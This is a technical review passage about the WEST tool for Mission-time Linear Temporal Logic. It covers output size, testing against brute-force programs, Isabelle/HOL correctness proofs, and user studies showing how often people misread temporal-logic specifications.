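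The bound is too high for long formulas, because it is calculated as if merging never removed anything. Merging removes duplicates, and there are only 3^N different rows with N places, so a fully merged list has at most 3^N rows. N is the number of propositions times the computation length, and it grows much more slowly than the bound. But 3^N is still 531,441 for the twelve places of the robot formula, so this limit doesn't show that WEST is fast.

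Elwing and colleagues ran four simulations of 1,000 random formulas each on a server with 376 GB of memory.

| Simulation | Levels of nesting | Propositions | Longest interval | Largest time bound | Outliers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 20 | none |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | none |

WEST finished nearly all of the formulas in under 10 seconds, and the output was typically under 5,000 characters. Most of the outliers had one Until or Release operator nested inside another, such as (p0 = p1) U[2,9] (p1 U[7,9] p3). Elwing and colleagues argue that such nesting is unlikely in practice because it doesn't occur in the specifications of four published projects, including Robonaut2 and the drone traffic system.

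All four projects came from Rozier's own group, so they are weak evidence of what other engineers would write. One of the outliers, G[3,7](p9 U[0,4] p0), also has only one Until, inside a Globally. This is a natural form for a requirement such as "at every timestep in this phase, the valve stays open until the pressure drops".

The simulations also stop at two levels of nesting, counting "and", "or" and "implies" as levels. The robot and door formulas each have three. The results are encouraging for very simple formulas, but they don't cover the formula in WEST's own tutorial.

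### Whether anyone can read the output

Elwing and colleagues describe 5,000 characters as roughly the length of a paragraph. That would be a long paragraph in English, about 800 words, and WEST's output is rows of symbols, not English. With ten propositions and 21 timesteps, each row has 210 symbols and 20 commas, so 5,000 characters is about 22 rows. The formula F[0,20] p9, which means that p9 is true at some timestep from 0 to 20, produces almost 5,000 characters. Its list has 21 rows, each with a single 1 and 209 Ss.

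The door formulas give a mixed result too, because an engineer could spot the faulty one from its list but could hardly confirm the correct one by reading. For the faulty version, with F in place of the outer G, WEST's rules produce 25 rows that fix one value each. Eleven of them require only that there is no command at some particular timestep, which makes the mistake obvious. The correct version needs at least 495 rows, or about 20,000 characters, however a program merges them. Opening the door more often or giving fewer commands can never violate this formula, so every minimal set of values that guarantees its truth needs its own row, and there are 495 such sets.

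Better merging would shorten some lists. The formula "p0 or p1 or (not p0 and not p1)" is true on every trace, so its ideal output is the single row SS. WEST instead produces 1S, S1 and 00, which it cannot merge because every pair differs in two places. Wang and colleagues give these three rows as an example of a list that merging fails to reduce.

Elwing and colleagues proved a theorem that covers this case. It applies to a list with n columns, not counting commas, and n+1 rows. If every column contains exactly one 1 and one 0, with S everywhere else, the rows together match every trace.

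The proof removes one row at a time. The n columns contain 2n fixed values spread over n+1 rows, so at least one row has fewer than two. If that row has none, it matches every trace and the proof is finished. If it has one, say a 0 in the first column, it matches every trace with 0 there, so the other rows only have to match the traces with 1 there. Deleting that row and the first column leaves a smaller list with the same pattern, and repeating the step eventually leaves one column containing a 1 and a 0, which covers both values.

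The theorem doesn't cover every list that matches all traces. The rows 101, S1S, 1S0 and 0SS together match every trace, but the theorem doesn't apply to them because the first column has two 1s. Using the theorem is also slow, because a program has to search subsets of the rows for the pattern, and each additional row doubles the number of subsets. Elwing and colleagues tested their algorithm on 100 sets of rows with 10 to 25 columns, which took more than an hour in total. They advise against running the algorithm as part of WEST.

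An engineer who only wants to know whether a formula is always true can run WEST on its negation, as in the satisfiability check. If WEST returns an empty list, no trace of the computation length violates the formula.

Even a perfect merging procedure wouldn't give each formula a single shortest list. "p0 or p1" is true on three of the four one-timestep traces, and the lists "S1, 1S" and "S1, 10" each describe those three in two rows. One row can't describe them, because the number of traces that a row matches is always a power of two. Two formulas with the same meaning can therefore have different lists, and a reader comparing the lists by eye may see a difference in meaning that doesn't exist.

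It is safer to have WEST compute the difference between two formulas f and g by entering "f and not g", and then "g and not f". For the robot formula and the version with p2 at timestep 3, each entry gives a single row. The traces that satisfy only the robot formula match 111,S1S,S1S,S10, and those that satisfy only the other version match 110,S1S,S1S,S11. This works well when an engineer is choosing between two written formulas. It can't help someone who hasn't written their misreading down as a formula, and who still has to notice a surprising trace.

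## Testing and proving the tools, and what is known about their users, 2023–2026

Engineers who use WEST trust its list over their own reading of a formula, so an error in the list could lead them to change a correct formula or approve a wrong one. Temporal-logic tools do make errors, as Rozier and Vardi found when many of the explicit-state tools they tested gave wrong answers. WEST's developers have tested the program against other programs and proved its algorithm correct in Isabelle/HOL.

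### Tests on 1,662 formulas

Elwing and colleagues proved their algorithm correct by hand, but the code that implements it could still contain mistakes. To test the code, they drew a graph of the routines that WEST's main routine can call and generated a formula for every path through the graph up to a fixed depth. Testing p0 U[0,t] p1 for every t from 0 to 99 would mostly have run the same lines of code a hundred times.

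The main routine handles constants and atomic propositions directly. For Finally and Globally it calls itself on one smaller formula, and for "and", "or", Until and Release it calls itself on two. So if there are N formulas at one depth, there are 2N + 4N² at the next. Starting from two, this gives 20 formulas at depth one, 1,640 at depth two and 10,761,680 at depth three. That was too many to run, so testing stopped at depth two.

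They compared WEST's output with that of a brute-force program, which checks every possible trace directly against the operators' definitions. With four atomic propositions and at most five timesteps, a formula had up to 2^20 traces, or about a million. The brute-force program took nearly nine hours on the 1,640 formulas, and WEST took under 30 minutes on the same machine. The results matched on every formula.

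This is good evidence that each operator works, both alone and nested inside another. It is weaker evidence for long intervals, because with five timesteps the upper bounds of two nested operators can add up to at most four. The door formula needs fourteen timesteps and has three levels of nesting. The same team also wrote both programs from the same definitions, so a misreading of a definition could be in both.

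Wang, Gamboa-Guzman and Rozier describe a faster version of the tool in *WEST*, an article in *Science of Computer Programming*. The new version replaces text strings with bitsets, which let a processor handle many symbols at once. This makes its speed more predictable for users, which matters in an interactive tool. Wang and colleagues ran both versions on 2,400 random formulas with two levels of nesting and a limit of 60 seconds each. The original timed out twice and the new version never did. On formulas with seven to twelve levels, far beyond the 2023 simulations, the new version timed out more often as the depth increased.

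The developers checked the new version on all 1,662 formulas of depths zero, one and two. They compared it with the original WEST, the R2U2 monitor, a direct C++ implementation of the MLTL definitions, and a solver that lists every solution to a formula translated into propositional logic. A public package, *Artifact for "WEST"* (2025), lets others repeat these checks.

R2U2's documentation defines Release differently from WEST, so a monitor that followed that definition should have disagreed with WEST on some Release formulas when the two tools were compared, unless the testers first rewrote Release in terms of Until. The documentation may be wrong about what the monitor does.

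### The Isabelle/HOL proof

In 2025 Wang, Kosaian and Rozier replaced the hand proof with a computer-checked one. Their main theorem covers every MLTL formula with well-formed intervals and every trace at least as long as the formula's computation length. Such a trace satisfies the formula if and only if it matches at least one row of the list the algorithm produces. The hand proof covered only traces of exactly the computation length.

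The Isabelle development is about 7,400 lines long, and many of those lines prove steps that look obvious on paper. Elwing and colleagues argued in about 15 lines that WEST intersects two lists correctly. The Isabelle proof took about 1,800, because Wang and colleagues had to prove the claim for single timesteps, then for rows, then for whole lists. About 1,300 more lines prove that merging rows never changes the set of traces. The team left merging out at first, and added it when they realised the program would be too slow without it.

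Kosaian and colleagues report filling gaps in the hand proof, but they report no error in the WEST algorithm. They did find an error elsewhere in the 2023 work, in the hand proof that Release can be rewritten as Until. The result was true, and Isabelle's automation found a correct argument for the faulty step.

Isabelle can also turn definitions into a working program. Wang and colleagues generated one in Haskell and compared its output lists with WEST's on the 1,662 formulas. Because different lists can describe the same traces, they wrote a simple equivalence check that expands both lists in full, and proved that any two lists it accepts match the same traces.

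The check accepted 1,658 of the 1,662 pairs and timed out after four hours on the other four. An older, unproved procedure accepted all 1,662. The Haskell program and the optimized WEST produced identical lists on 1,547 formulas.

The proof doesn't cover the hand-written C++ program that engineers use, its graphical interface, or the script that reads in formulas for the Haskell program. Nobody has fully verified Isabelle's code generator either. Wang and colleagues also proved only one direction of the equivalence check, so in principle it could reject two equivalent lists and cause a false alarm, though there were no false alarms.

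A more serious limit is that all these comparisons used the same small formulas. A mistake in the C++ code that appears only with long intervals could have gone undetected in all of them. For a critical formula, an engineer could also run the Haskell program that Wang and Kosaian (2025) published with the proof in *Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic to Regular Expressions*. It is often nearly as fast as the optimized WEST, but it timed out on eight of the 2,400 random formulas and on most of those with seven or more levels.

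### Formula progression and oracles for monitors

Testing a monitor requires an oracle, a known correct answer to compare with the monitor's verdict. In *MLTL Benchmark Generation via Formula Progression*, Li and Rozier (2018) write that monitoring tools had remained comparatively untested because few benchmarks came with oracles. They generated benchmarks with oracles using formula progression, a technique from the 1990s that, at each timestep of a trace, replaces the formula with what the rest of the trace must satisfy.

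For p U[a,b] q, where p and q are atomic propositions, the rules are:

- If a is greater than 0, the interval has not started, so subtract 1 from both bounds.
- If a is 0 and b is greater than 0, the result is True if q is true now. If q is false and p is true, the result is p U[0,b−1] q. If both are false, the result is False.
- If a and b are both 0, this is the last chance, and the result is the current value of q.

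Here is brake U[1,2] signal on a trace of three timesteps:

| Timestep | Brake | Signal | What remains of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | no | brake U[0,1] signal |
| 1 | on | no | brake U[0,0] signal |
| 2 | off | yes | True |

The trace satisfies the formula even though the brake was off at timestep 0, before the interval starts.

A monitor gives a verdict for every timestep, so the oracle must too. Suppose the trace continues for two more timesteps with the brake off and no signal. Starting the process at timestep 1 gives True, because the signal comes one step later. Starting at timestep 2 gives False. The oracle is therefore "true at 0, true at 1, false at 2", and a monitor that reports anything else on this trace has a bug or uses a different definition of Until.

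An incorrect oracle would make a correct monitor look faulty. Kosaian and colleagues formalised progression in Isabelle and found that a corollary and two of the three main theorems in the 2018 paper were false as stated. All the errors involved traces that end too early.

For example, the 2018 paper's correctness theorem was that a trace satisfies a formula exactly when progression over the whole trace leaves a formula equivalent to True. A trace with one timestep satisfies G[1,3] False because the trace ends before the interval starts, but progression leaves G[0,2] False, which is not equivalent to True. The same formula refutes the corollary that a satisfied formula stays satisfied however the trace continues, because the trace no longer satisfies it after one more timestep.

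Both results hold if the trace is at least as long as the formula's computation length. Kosaian and colleagues proved that, under this condition, progression always ends in a formula equivalent to True or False, and later timesteps cannot change the verdict. Their proof of the correctness theorem took about 1,000 lines of Isabelle, compared with six lines in the original paper.

They argue that the extra condition is a minor restriction because real traces are long. It still matters at the end of a recording, because the last few verdicts depend on unrecorded timesteps. The errors are also a reason to want a machine-checked proof of WEST, whose correctness had rested on hand proofs from the same laboratory.

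### Dividing a formula into cases

The language of a formula is the set of traces that satisfy it. In *Language Partitioning for Mission-Time Linear Temporal Logic*, Rosentrater, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied ways to divide this set into parts. In a partition, every satisfying trace belongs to exactly one part. In *Formalizing MLTL in Isabelle/HOL*, Wang, Kosaian and Rosentrater (2025) proved that an algorithm for computing partitions is correct and exported it as a Haskell program.

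WEST's rows for p0 U[0,2] p1 overlap, so they don't partition the formula's 42 satisfying traces. Grouping the traces by when p1 first becomes true would give a partition, with parts of 32, 8 and 2 traces.

For validation, engineers could use the parts as a list of cases to review. Only two of the 42 satisfying traces have p1 arriving at the last possible moment, so an engineer who picks a trace at random would see this case less than 5% of the time. An engineer who looks at one trace from each part is certain to see it.

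### How well people read and write temporal logic

These tests and proofs don't measure whether WEST helps its users. Elwing and colleagues call its features "immensely useful" for validation but report no user experiments, and Wang and colleagues tested only the software. However, researchers outside the group have measured how well people work with formulas alone.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake explaining LTL and nobody in the audience noticed. They first had 90 students in a logic course write and answer questions about LTL. They then gave the most revealing questions to 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students from a third year.

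| Group | Wrong when translating LTL to English | Wrong when translating English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students | 24% | 47% |

The questions were chosen because they produced mistakes, so error rates on ordinary formulas may be lower. But the formulas were also very short, and the researchers still got more than a quarter of the formulas they wrote wrong. The most common writing mistake was leaving out a G. When reading formulas, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 showed signs of believing that "p until q" can be true even if q never happens.

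People did better at judging single traces. When the 57 students were asked whether a given trace satisfied a given formula, 64 of their 513 answers, or about one in eight, showed a misconception.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, studied a task closer to validation. They showed 62 people a starting position in a simple game of capture the flag and a specification in Signal Temporal Logic that constrained the blue team's moves. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases and earned extra money for correct answers.

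Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options. They did well when the specification was valid but were wrong more often than right when it allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped checking once they had imagined one winning plan. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

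Participants saw each specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. They preferred the text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. Siu told MIT News that the specifications were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". But the game was new to everyone, and the team doesn't claim that the numbers would hold for engineers checking a system they know.

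Training hasn't solved the problem so far. In a follow-up study reported in *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) compared three groups, which had no active learning, active learning, or active learning with feedback. Average accuracy was 65%, higher than in the earlier study, but the groups didn't differ significantly, so the training can't explain the increase.

### What the studies imply for a tool that shows traces

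Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example executions alongside a specification, though they didn't test the idea. WEST shows such examples and works out which behaviours a formula allows, the step that participants found hard. The engineer still has to decide whether those behaviours are the right ones.

WEST could help users notice a mistake that Greenman and colleagues often saw. Participants wrote G(Red) U (not Red), where Red means that a red light is on. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, but under the standard definition of Until it is true whenever the light is off at the first timestep, because "not Red" is then fulfilled immediately. Its negation is also satisfiable, so a satisfiability check would accept the formula. For an MLTL version, (G[0,2] Red) U[0,2] (not Red), WEST's rules give a single row, 0,S,S,S, which shows that the formula only requires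 the light to be off at the start.

Some participants made another error, reading G(Red implies (X not Red and X X Red)) as "the red light blinks forever", although a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues suggest that participants might have realised this if they had also had to give one satisfying trace and one violating trace.

The tendency to approve specifications is harder to fix. On about 23% of the traces that satisfy the faulty door formula, F[0,10](cmd implies F[0,3] open), the door fails to open in time after some command. An engineer who looked at ten satisfying traces chosen uniformly at random would have a 93% chance of getting at least one that showed the failure. But each trace has 28 values, and someone who expects the formula to be right may not look closely enough to notice.

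Users' opinions are not enough to establish whether they do notice, because Siu and colleagues' participants preferred a format that didn't make them more accurate. The available evidence for a comparable tool, STL Debugger, is opinion. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes the tool, which generates example behaviours for formulas in Signal Temporal Logic. The paper's authors used the tool while formalising driving scenarios and found it useful even for people with a background in logic, such as themselves.
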